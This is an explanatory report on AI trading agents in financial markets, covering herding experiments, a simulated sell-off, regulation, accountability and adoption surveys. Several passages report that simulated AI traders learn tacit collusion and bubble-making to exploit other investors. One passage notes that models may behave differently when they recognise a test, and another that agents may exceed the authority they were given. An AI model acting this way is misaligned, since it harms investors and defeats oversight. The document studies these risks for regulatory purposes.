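A market-wide stop for AI would be harder to build than an ordinary circuit breaker. To halt only the agents that run on a faulty model, an exchange would need to know which orders came from them. India's rules require an identifier on each algorithmic order, but it doesn't necessarily reveal which company's model is behind the algorithm. The stop would also remove the agents' offers to buy, so other traders would have to be able to take their place. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues for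 segmented markets that preserve a human fallback, because people may be unable to understand or predict what AI agents will do. That would make a stop safer, but a market that people keep only as a reserve may have few buyers when everyone suddenly needs it.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. It links this mainly to cyber and operational risks, and warns that shared technologies and providers are connecting financial firms more closely. A trading firm's kill switch therefore has to work even when its AI provider is down.

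### Do AI traders herd?

The experiments seem to conflict. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic test in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset and can see what earlier traders did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own clue 61 to 97 percent of the time, while finance professionals had done so 46 to 51 percent of the time. The models copied one another in chains in 0 to 9 percent of their decisions, and the professionals did so in about 20 percent of theirs.

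But agents can make similar trades without copying one another. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested agents on cryptocurrency data without letting them communicate, and varied how much of their information overlapped. The average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 with no overlap to 0.41 with complete overlap. Every agent in the Hansen and Lee test had its own clue, but real agents mostly read the same news, which is probably why 1,544 of the cryptocurrency agents that Barton and colleagues studied bought the same token within an hour.

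Agents that trade alike can make prices more accurate when their shared information is right, but they become dangerous when it is wrong. In the simulations of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models took a larger share of trading, because the models had accurate information and corrected mispricing. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a study that misled all ten of the trading models it tested by making barely visible changes to news headlines, such as swapping letters for near-identical characters. In the worst case, changes affecting one stock on one day cut a model's total return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points.

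According to the same article, Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen examined nearly a million institutional fund holdings and found that portfolios became more similar as AI use spread, especially at the firms that used it most. The data come from actual investments, but firms that adopt AI may also be alike in other ways that could explain the similarity.

### A simulated sell-off

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage a noticeable share of the money for private clients. The simulation used 33 years of returns on 20 large US stocks. Each client's agent ran on one of a few AI models, formed a view of each stock and adjusted the portfolio through trades, which moved prices. Software also checked each portfolio's risk every day. Half the agents sold when volatility rose above a target, and 30 percent halved their holdings after a loss of 15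 percent.

Selling of this kind feeds on itself. If a 1 percent fall triggers sales that push prices down another 0.5 percent, those trigger sales worth 0.25 percent, and so on until the total reaches 2 percent. In general,

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

where κ is the further fall that each 1 percent fall causes. At κ = 0.8 the total is five times the first fall, and at κ = 1 it has no limit. In most of Kohli's simulations κ shrinks as selling grows, because each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, so the spirals die out.

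Kohli found that in the worst 1 percent of cases, agents alone caused a five-day fall of 0.62 percent when they managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that held identical views but reviewed each client monthly.

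The obvious suspect is that so many agents run on the same model. Kohli calculated how many independent investors the agents' views amount to, however many clients they serve:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here *h* is the share of variation in views that comes from the client's own circumstances (0.4), and *ρ* is the share of the remaining variation that all AI models have in common (0.48). *H* is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, which is 0.66 because one provider has about 80 percent of chatbot use. The result is about 2. It would be only 3.5 even with countless equally small providers.

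Yet spreading clients over more providers didn't reduce the market-wide falls, which the synchronized risk checks caused. Similar views mostly led agents to sell one stock and buy another, which crowds particular stocks but doesn't lower the whole market.

| Change to the simulation | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
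| Capping the agents' daily trading once it gets large | −35% |
| Giving clients different risk settings | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The number of providers did matter when one of them failed. False pessimistic information pushed the market down 1.05 percent when it reached the agents of a provider with 80 percent of clients, compared with 0.19 percent when it reached the agents of one of ten equal providers.

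Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, but made the low point of 2008 slightly shallower, because the slow decline gave them time to sell early and start buying again by then.

The simulated agents follow fixed rules, and no market makers or bargain hunters anticipate their sales. Real falls could therefore be smaller or larger, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The combined benefit of the three changes is more convincing, because they cut the worst falls by more than half under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. Synchronized selling has also happened in real markets without a shared AI model. In October 1987, institutions that used a common formula to sell as prices fell contributed to the crash.

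### Collusion without communication

Agents could also harm a market by competing too little. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth. If they trade aggressively on that knowledge, the price quickly moves to the true value and their profits disappear. They earn more if they all hold back, but each is tempted to trade more than the others.

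The speculators used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that scores every action in each situation by its past profits, usually chooses the action with the highest score, and updates that score after each result. The programs couldn't communicate, and they had only the latest asset values and the previous price. They still learned, in one of two ways, to trade less aggressively and earn more than they would have under competition.

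When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, the programs learned to punish overtrading. If the price moved too far from its usual level, a sign that somebody had traded too much, they all traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. When random trading was heavy, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose aggressive trading pays 12 on average, cautious trading pays a steady 10, and the program gives its latest result a weight of 30 percent. One unlucky loss of 8 cuts its score for aggressive trading from 12 to 6 (0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 8). The program switches to caution and may never try aggressive trading often enough to correct the score. The economists call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity. Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

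Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the economists themselves say there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection to the word is fair and could matter a great deal in court, but it matters less to other investors, who trade at worse prices whatever the behavior is called.

A stronger reason for caution is that all the speculators in the simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say identical algorithms help collusion but aren't necessary for it, and they describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept. Real trading firms use many different systems and have strong incentives to find a strategy that beats the others. Dou and colleagues reply that firms might avoid better algorithms for fear of starting a race that wipes out everyone's profits, but this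 seems unlikely in a market with many competitors, any of which could start the race.

A later paper by the same economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, models speculators that plan several steps ahead in a market where some investors buy whatever has been rising. The speculators buy together to start a bubble, wait for those investors to follow, and then sell to them. Goldstein (2026) reports that AI algorithms learn to do this, which makes prices more volatile and the market more fragile.

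Testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal any of this because, as Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, each algorithm learns from an environment made up partly of other algorithms. A regulator could run several together in a simulation, force one to trade aggressively and see how the rest react. If they retaliate, they have probably learned to punish aggressive trading. If they carry on as before, high profits may come from the learning flaw instead.

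### Could anyone see it coming?

Volatility is an obvious but poor guide to trading agents' effect on a market. In Kohli's simulation, annual volatility rose only from 19.5 percent without agents to 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market, because their effect was concentrated in a few bad days.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* proves a more general version of this. In its simplest model, each return is last period's direction multiplied by a feedback strength, plus news. Traders chase the last move if the feedback is positive and trade against it if the feedback is negative. Two markets with equally strong but opposite feedback have the same volatility and turnover. But when feedback is as strong as a typical piece of news, episodes of stress last an average of 6.3 periods with positive feedback and 1.2 with negative feedback.

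The difference shows in the order of the returns, because moves in the first market tend to continue. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between one return and the next, an analyst needs about 780 returns, which is three years of daily data or two days of minute-by-minute data. Minute-by-minute returns are also correlated for many harmless reasons, and prices will have moved by the time the analyst has enough data.

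Watching orders could give an earlier warning, but each broker sees only its own customers' orders and can't easily share them. Kohli proposes that brokers report only totals, with random noise added to protect customers' privacy. Kohli's fragility index combines the agents' total trading with public prices. In simulated markets that weren't used to fit it, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in later price falls, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. All those markets came from the same simulator, so the index still needs to be tested on real trading.

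The totals could also drive the cap on agents' daily trading. With strong privacy protection and 10 million clients, the noise didn't change how often the cap applied, but with 100,000 clients the cap applied on an extra 23 percent of days, mostly for no good reason. A regulator would have to choose the threshold carefully, since the strictest version Kohli tested restricted trading on more than half of days.

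## Who is accountable for an automated trade

Knight and Citigroup paid large fines as firms, although particular people had left old code in a router at Knight and a basket order without a hard limit at Citigroup. A firm that wants someone to answer for its trading agents first faces what economists call the principal–agent problem. The person who delegates a task (the principal) has different aims from the delegate and usually knows less about what is going on.

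Suppose a trader receives 10 percent of any profit as a bonus and pays nothing toward a loss. A bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $12 million costs the firm $1 million on average, but it earns the trader an average of $500,000. Firms discourage such bets by spreading bonuses over several years, reclaiming them after a loss and firing people. The trader may also be ashamed to lose a client's money. None of these deterrents works on software, so a learned policy rewarded with the same formula will take the same bet unless its developers change the formula, for instance by subtracting losses in full.

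It is hard to write a scoring formula that captures everything the firm wants. A trader judged only on average price has a reason to leave the expensive shares unbought, and an execution policy scored the same way may learn to do so. Unlike the policy, the trader knows that the fund manager will ask why those shares weren't bought.

A firm sets some of a language-model agent's aims through its instructions, but others come from training by an AI company that knows nothing about the firm. However, software is much easier to investigate than a person, because the firm can log every order, copy the agent and replay a decision with one input changed. Explaining the agent's actions will still usually take the firm much longer than establishing what they were.

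### What Hall asks of trading managers

Jonathan Hall's speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) applied this problem to deep neural networks that choose and execute trades. Hall, a former trader, was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. He described two ways such a network could go wrong. It may not do what its developers asked, for example if a tiny change in prices flips its signal from buy to strong sell. It may also do exactly what they asked when they asked for the wrong thing. A network trained only to maximise profit could learn to make crises worse because it earns most during them, and nobody would notice this on an ordinary day.

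Hall held that "the buck stops with the manager", as on a human trading desk. A manager who deploys a complex model has chosen it over a simpler one, so the manager answers for any harm that the extra complexity causes. Hall didn't accept the excuse that a simplified explanation of the model had predicted something else.

Suppose the explanation of a trading policy is that it sells when volatility rises. This is true of a policy that always sells gradually, but also of one that sells gradually until volatility reaches a level absent from its training data and then sells everything. The manager needs to know which of the two the firm is running.

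Managers should therefore train these models extensively, test them in a sandbox with other trading agents, and search for hidden behavior that might amplify a shock. They should monitor the models for erratic output and constrain them with stop-loss limits and a kill switch. Testing must continue after deployment, because a model that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier or adapt to its competitors. Hall also mentioned a less dangerous approach that firms were already using, in which deep learning finds the trading signals and a more predictable algorithm does the trading.

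Hall was cautiously optimistic that developers could train a model to follow the regulator's rule book, much as Anthropic had trained language models on a written "constitution". Each firm would have to fit the rules to its own model and keep reinforcing them. Regulators or trading venues could make this compulsory, but he wasn't sure they needed to, since they already hold managers to the rules. Someone would also have to test whether the model values compliance itself or merely avoids getting caught, which is very hard with models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

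Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026, near the end of his time on the committee. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), he used three case studies to argue that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", although neither delegation nor misaligned delegates are new. He asked for governance, transparency and accountability, and for agents that comply with the current rules, but didn't advocate new regulations. He also warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

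The comparison with human delegates is a good guide to who should take the blame. It is less useful for deciding how to control the software, because the firm can't influence it through pay or dismissal and has to rely more on records, approvals and locked settings.

### Accountability inside the firm

A manager can answer only for algorithms the firm knows it has. In its 2018 statement SS5/18, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to keep an inventory of their trading algorithms and the controls on them. An entry for the learned policy in the earlier example might look like this.

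| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Executes orders in large US stocks after a trader has chosen the stock and the amount |
| Owner | Head of electronic trading |
| Version | 3.2, with its settings and training data |
| Validator | An analyst who reports to the chief risk officer |
| Approvals | Owner, risk management and compliance, 4 March |
| Limits | $100,000 per child order, 10 percent of market volume |
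| Known weaknesses | Expensive in the last ten minutes of trading; untested after a trading halt |
| Who can stop it | Any trader on the desk, or the risk manager on duty |
| Next review | 4 March next year, or before any material change |

The firm also has to decide what to list as one strategy. ESMA warns that some firms may treat many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. If a firm lists 2,000 strategies and spends half a day on each, the annual review takes 1,000 working days, and the firm will be tempted to skimp. If it lists only one, the review can't show which algorithm caused a problem. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective, such as market making, and results in observable trading behavior.

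The validator's job is to find faults in the algorithm, so the validator shouldn't report to someone whose bonus depends on it. ESMA applies a similar test to the staff who monitor live trading. Under that test, the head of a trading desk doesn't qualify because they aren't independent of the desk's traders, and technology staff don't qualify because they lack the power to challenge a trader.

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with the people who know the details. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

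It is easy to explain how a volume-weighted schedule reaches a decision, but nobody can fully explain how a large language model does. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a Bank of England forum with industry members, distinguish between explaining a system's overall behavior and explaining a single decision. For a single trade, a firm can at least record what the model read, what it proposed, and which checks the order passed. This record is stronger evidence than the model's own account of its reasons.

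Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a firm to carry out an annual self-assessment of its algorithms and trading systems, its governance and approvals, its business continuity plans, and its overall compliance with MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading. The risk management function is primarily responsible for the assessment, internal audit reviews it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each article of RTS 6 and to explain its overall conclusion. National regulators should also check how the assessment deals with AI.

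An annual assessment can miss a great deal, since a firm might replace its language model three times between assessments. The firm's control over changes matters more from day to day than the assessment does.

### Two Sigma's unlocked settings

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to make predictions that drive its clients' trades. It kept some of the models' settings in a database that its modelers could edit without approval. According to an SEC order of January 2025, employees had recognized weaknesses in the models' controls by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023.

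A Two Sigma modeler made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, starting in November 2021. As a result, the firm made investments it would not otherwise have made.

| Consequence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shortfall for the clients who did worse | About $165 million |
| Extra gains for the clients who did better | More than $400 million |
| Repaid to the clients who did worse | $165 million |
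| Civil penalties, split equally between two Two Sigma companies | $90 million |

The changes raised clients' total returns, but one client's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. An investment adviser owes a duty to each client, and the SEC found that Two Sigma had breached it. The SEC also found that the firm lacked adequate written policies on the known weaknesses and failed to supervise the modeler. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings.

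In September 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC accused the modeler of fraud, alleging that the changes made the models look more valuable and increased the modeler's pay. If that is right, this was an ordinary principal–agent problem between an employer and an employee, and the software ran as configured. A database that rejected any change without a second person's approval would have made the scheme much harder. Even if Two Sigma had taken two years to build one, it would have finished eight months before the changes began.

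The order also dealt with agreements that required departing employees to state that they hadn't filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC found that these agreements broke its whistleblower rule. They discourage reports from the people most likely to know about a weakness their firm has left unfixed.

A language-model agent has even more settings that someone could change without touching the code, such as its instructions and its news sources. Members of the AI Consortium discussed how SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, applies to prompts and to the retrieval layers that fetch documents for a model. It is sensible to require the same approval for these changes as for code changes.

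### When another company built the agent

According to ESMA, a firm that buys an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The firm must understand the algorithm well enough to oversee it, have access to the supplier's test documents and records, and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement, the contract can commit the supplier to meeting it, but the firm still answers to the regulator. ESMA also expects the firm to help calibrate the pre-trade limits instead of leaving that to the supplier.

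Several firms can share responsibility for one order. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers both firms to be trading algorithmically. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must ensure that those clients follow the rules, and is solely responsible for clients that aren't investment firms under MiFID II. If a company outside the EU supplies the algorithm and isn't authorized in the EU, the EU firm that uses the algorithm is solely responsible.

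These duties are hard to fulfill when the supplier is a large AI company. Members of the AI Consortium said that firms may have little control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice, and may know little about how the models are designed. According to Legal 500's summary of an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third-party systems made up 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. For such systems, 81 percent of respondents relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

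A firm may also recover less under a contract than it expects. If a supplier charges $200,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees, the firm can recover at most 4 percent of a $5 million loss.

A British banking case shows that an executive can be personally liable for trusting a supplier too much. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier adequately. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them enough. A head of trading who accepts an AI company's word that a new model behaves like the old one could face the same criticism.

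### Who answers personally

Fines on a firm come out of its shareholders' money, so they may do little to change how its managers behave. Britain has gone furthest in trying to fix this. Under its Senior Managers Regime, banks and other financial firms must set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalize the manager if it shows that they didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

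This standard is more lenient than Hall's. A manager who thoroughly tested a complex model may have taken reasonable steps even if the model later failed in a way nobody foresaw. Hall would still hold the manager responsible for choosing the complex model.

Less senior staff come under a separate certification regime. It covers people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or decide whether an algorithm complies with the rules. Their firm must certify every year that they are fit for the job. SS5/18 also expects a bank's board to approve its governance framework for algorithmic trading.

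The US regulates individuals differently. FINRA requires brokers to have written supervisory procedures and designated supervisors. Since January 2017, it has also required the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a stock-trading algorithm to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. Those who supervise this work day to day must also register.

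FINRA's registration rule suits brokers that write their own algorithms. If a broker instead builds an agent on a commercial language model, most of the people who shaped the agent's behavior work for an AI company and never register with FINRA. The broker's employee may have written only a page of instructions. That employee has probably designed a trading strategy under the rule, but knows far less about how it works than a programmer who wrote all the code would.

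In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give, and that their many steps can make decisions hard to audit. It suggests that firms track what agents do, restrict what they can access and decide where a person should be involved. The report creates no new legal duties, but a broker that ignored it would find it harder to defend its supervision after an accident.

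| System | Who answers | Position on language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers Regime | The firm, and the senior manager for the area | The ordinary duty of reasonable steps applies |
| EU, RTS 6 | The firm, with clear internal lines of accountability | ESMA wants the annual self-assessment to cover AI |
| US, FINRA | The broker, its supervisors and its registered developers | Existing supervision rules apply, with non-binding advice on agents |
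| US, bank model-risk guidance | The bank | The 2026 version reportedly leaves them out |

The last row concerns US bank regulators' guidance on using models. The 2011 version, SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge and influence to get a model changed. The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, it may cover a bank's learned execution policy but not the language model that selects what to buy. Bank examiners can still object to unsafe practices, but a bank has less idea beforehand of what examiners will expect.

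The EU's AI Act does little to fill this gap. According to ESMA, the act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so its strictest requirements don't apply to trading firms, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. Disclosure duties may apply if the system interacts directly with people.

### When nobody intended the trade

Some offenses depend on a person's intent. In futures markets, US law bans spoofing, which it describes as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under this ban. Coscia's programs had placed and canceled large orders within fractions of a second, and their programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy.

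Programmers are harder to convict. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for a trader who used it to spoof. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge, the jury couldn't agree on the charges of aiding and abetting spoofing, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019.

If a trading agent learned to spoof during training, without any instruction like Coscia's, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who intended it. European and British market abuse law depends less on intent in civil cases, because the test is whether the orders gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading signal. US regulators would find it easier to pursue the firm for poor supervision than a person for spoofing.

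If a manager learns from a surveillance alert what the policy is doing and leaves it running, a court could infer intent much more easily than if the manager had not known. This gives managers an incentive not to look, which is one argument for making surveillance compulsory, as Article 13 of RTS 6 does.

### What regulators found when they looked

Firms don't always perform their existing duties well. When the FCA reviewed algorithmic trading controls in August 2025, it found that annual self-assessments varied in detail and that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the trading side. Staff who can't question an algorithm's owner will mostly repeat what the owner tells them in the self-assessment.

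The FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice in AI on 19 October 2026, based on firms' tests that year. Legal 500 reports that firms should know who is accountable before they deploy a system, rather than add governance afterwards. Senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems, and firms must stress-test those systems and plan for failure. The Bank and FCA survey found that controls on data risk before deployment were more common than continued monitoring, which suggests that firms pay more attention to the start of a system's life than to the rest of it.

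The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than serious accidents. If a fault causes ten near misses for each accident, a regulator that hears about both can learn from 11 events instead of one. The pop-up that a Citigroup trader closed in November 2020 was a warning of this kind, 18 months before the far larger error.

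### Are the existing rules enough?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and three other regulators stated jointly on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organization that deploys it. They are also looking for gaps in the rules. On 13 October, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had told MPs that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. He accepted that regulation may eventually have to extend to AI tools that give general information, which currently fall outside it, but considered this a question for society and Parliament.

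The Two Sigma case supports this view. The firm had left its models' settings open to unauthorized changes, and its duties to clients and to supervise were enough for the SEC to act without a law on AI or algorithms. Those duties will still apply when today's models are obsolete. But the SEC acted after the clients had lost money, more than five years after employees had noticed the problem.

Others think the rules will have to change. Breeden told the Sintra forum that regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that new accountability frameworks may be needed. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes the speech as her first signal that AI agents need rules of their own. Hall's November speech was therefore more conservative than that of Breeden, a senior colleague at the same institution, although both want better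 governance inside firms.

MPs have been more critical. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" was exposing the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on topics including how much assurance senior managers need about their AI systems.

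In April, the Bank of England's *Response to TSC Inquiry Report on AI in Financial Services* rejected the charge of taking a wait-and-see approach but accepted that risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. Six months earlier, Hall had told the Treasury Select Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

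Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI developers struggle to make their models well controlled, precise, explainable and replicable. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he also worried about whether banks can confirm that a customer has authorized an AI agent to act on an account. Without that confirmation, a bank cannot know whom the agent is acting for.

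The industry is also divided. Members of the AI Consortium said that broad principles could accommodate agents that act autonomously or keep learning, but expected keeping a "human in the loop" to become harder as agents move from the back office into markets. One suggested that firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. Some wanted specific controls for the riskiest uses, such as predefined circuit breakers, while others asked whether tailored controls are compatible with rules meant to treat all technologies alike.

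The case for more guidance is stronger than the case for new powers. Existing law usually identifies a responsible firm, and in Britain often a responsible person, but it is much less specific about what that person should have done. A head of trading can't easily tell whether reasonable steps for a language-model agent mean 100 test runs or 10,000, or whether the firm must repeat them each time the supplier updates the model. Written expectations would help careful managers and make careless ones easier to penalize. But detailed expectations go out of date quickly, and firms may do only what they list.

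Naming a responsible person can also leave them blamed for a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A head of trading who can't see the model's change log, refuse an update or switch the agent off would be in that position. A manager should insist on having all three powers before accepting ownership of an agent.

No one would be accountable for some harms under any of these regimes. The speculators that Dou and colleagues simulated learned to trade less aggressively without communicating, and Kohli's simulated agents deepened a crash by following ordinary risk rules at the same time. If real agents did this, investors would get worse prices even if every manager had taken reasonable steps and every self-assessment were accurate. In that case, regulators would have no firm to fine and would have to change the rules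 for the whole market.

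## What sets the pace of adoption

Most British financial firms that completed a full survey by regulators use AI agents, but very few let the agents trade. The best evidence is the survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA, reported in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies that responded, 86 percent used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 105 had deployed agents.

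| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one firm can run several kinds of agent. No more than 9 percent of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year.

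Two percent of 105 firms is about two firms, and even a random sample of 105 would leave a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 7 percent. This sample wasn't random, and Legal 500 notes that the results describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector. The 9 percent figure may also make trading firms look more cautious than they are, because the sample includes insurers and other companies that may rarely trade. If only 40 of the 105 traded actively, nine firms would be more than a fifth of the active traders.

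The contrast between 80 and 2 percent also leaves out the 46 percent of firms whose agents execute some actions within predefined rules. Those agents have something close to standing permission, but the firms mostly don't delegate trades to them. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to make trading decisions on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Yet large banks and hedge funds send huge numbers of child orders through ordinary execution algorithms every day. A volume-weighted schedule involves no AI, so a bank that uses one all day can truthfully report that no AI agent executes its trades.

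### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys from 2026 give very different figures. Portfolio.hu's *Kimondták az európai alapkezelők, mekkora elbocsátási hullámot hoz a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) covers a survey of 125 European fund companies by the industry associations EFAMA and ALFI. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* describes a separate study by the Hong Kong Academy of Finance. CIO Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarizes a global survey, apparently the one in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by CCAF, a research center at the University of Cambridge.

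| Survey | Firms with agents | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 80% | 2% have agents with broad autonomy |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 62% | 93% of those firms give agents autonomy |
| EFAMA and ALFI | 55% | Firms may define agents differently |
| Global survey | Over half experimenting | About 21% are past the pilot stage |
| SFC | 30% | Another 25% are running pilots |
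| Hong Kong Academy of Finance | 13% | Another 56% plan to use agents |

Estimates of adoption depend most on how autonomy is defined. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures imply that 58 percent of all the firms in its survey give agents autonomy, compared with 2 percent in the British survey. But if any action within predefined rules counts as autonomy, the British figure is at least 46 percent, and most of the gap disappears.

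Larger companies also tend to be further along in using AI. In the European survey, 41 percent of companies with more than 500 staff had reached the more advanced stages of AI use, compared with 9 percent of those with 50 or fewer. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten of the 196 British respondents accounted for 43 percent of all AI systems and 62 percent of the most important ones. The SFC approached large institutions, which is probably one reason its figure is more than twice the Academy's.

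The surveys also cover different kinds of work. In a Barclays survey of 410 investors in credit markets, where companies' bonds and loans trade, 77 percent of hedge funds said AI plays a limited role in trading and execution, Bloomberg reports. So did 84 percent of traditional fund managers and 88 percent of asset owners such as pension funds. Research was the most common use. Similarly, about 74 percent of the European fund companies use AI to analyze documents and 62 percent use it for investment research, but only 13 percent use it to build portfolios.

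*AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that capital markets firms increasingly rely on AI but seldom let it act independently. The article draws on research by a firm called The ValueExchange into work done after a trade, such as settlement, so it is only indirect evidence about execution.

Survey results can also depend on who answers. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers at large companies in seven sectors. For each of five types of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. The managers were reporting what they believed about their own teams, and few of those systems trade. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports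 that traders, by contrast, believe AI agents won't replace them soon, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders know the work better than most survey respondents, but they also have an obvious interest in that answer.

### How execution algorithms spread

Conventional execution algorithms offer a better test than opinions about the future, because they have already spread through some markets much faster than others.

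US stock markets became suitable for automated trading agents in the early 2000s. In 2001 the exchanges finished cutting the smallest price step from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent. Traders then found fewer shares on offer at each price, so they had more reason to split large orders. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its published prices automatically instead of having clerks do it by hand, starting with one group of stocks and adding others in stages.

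Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this schedule as a natural experiment in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). They estimated algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages and found that it rose in stocks as the exchange switched them over. The exchange didn't choose the dates to suit algorithmic traders, so this is good evidence that faster electronic prices caused the increase.

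Currency trading also changed quickly once its main electronic venues admitted computers. Alain Chaboud and colleagues studied one of these venues, EBS, in *Rise of the Machines* (2014). Computers took part in almost no trading there in 2003, but by the end of 2007 they were on at least one side of nearly 60 percent of euro–dollar trading. That figure includes firms trading for themselves, and execution algorithms have a much smaller share of the currency market. A company that needs €50 million can ask a bank for a single price for the whole amount and leave the bank with the risk, so it has less need to split the order.

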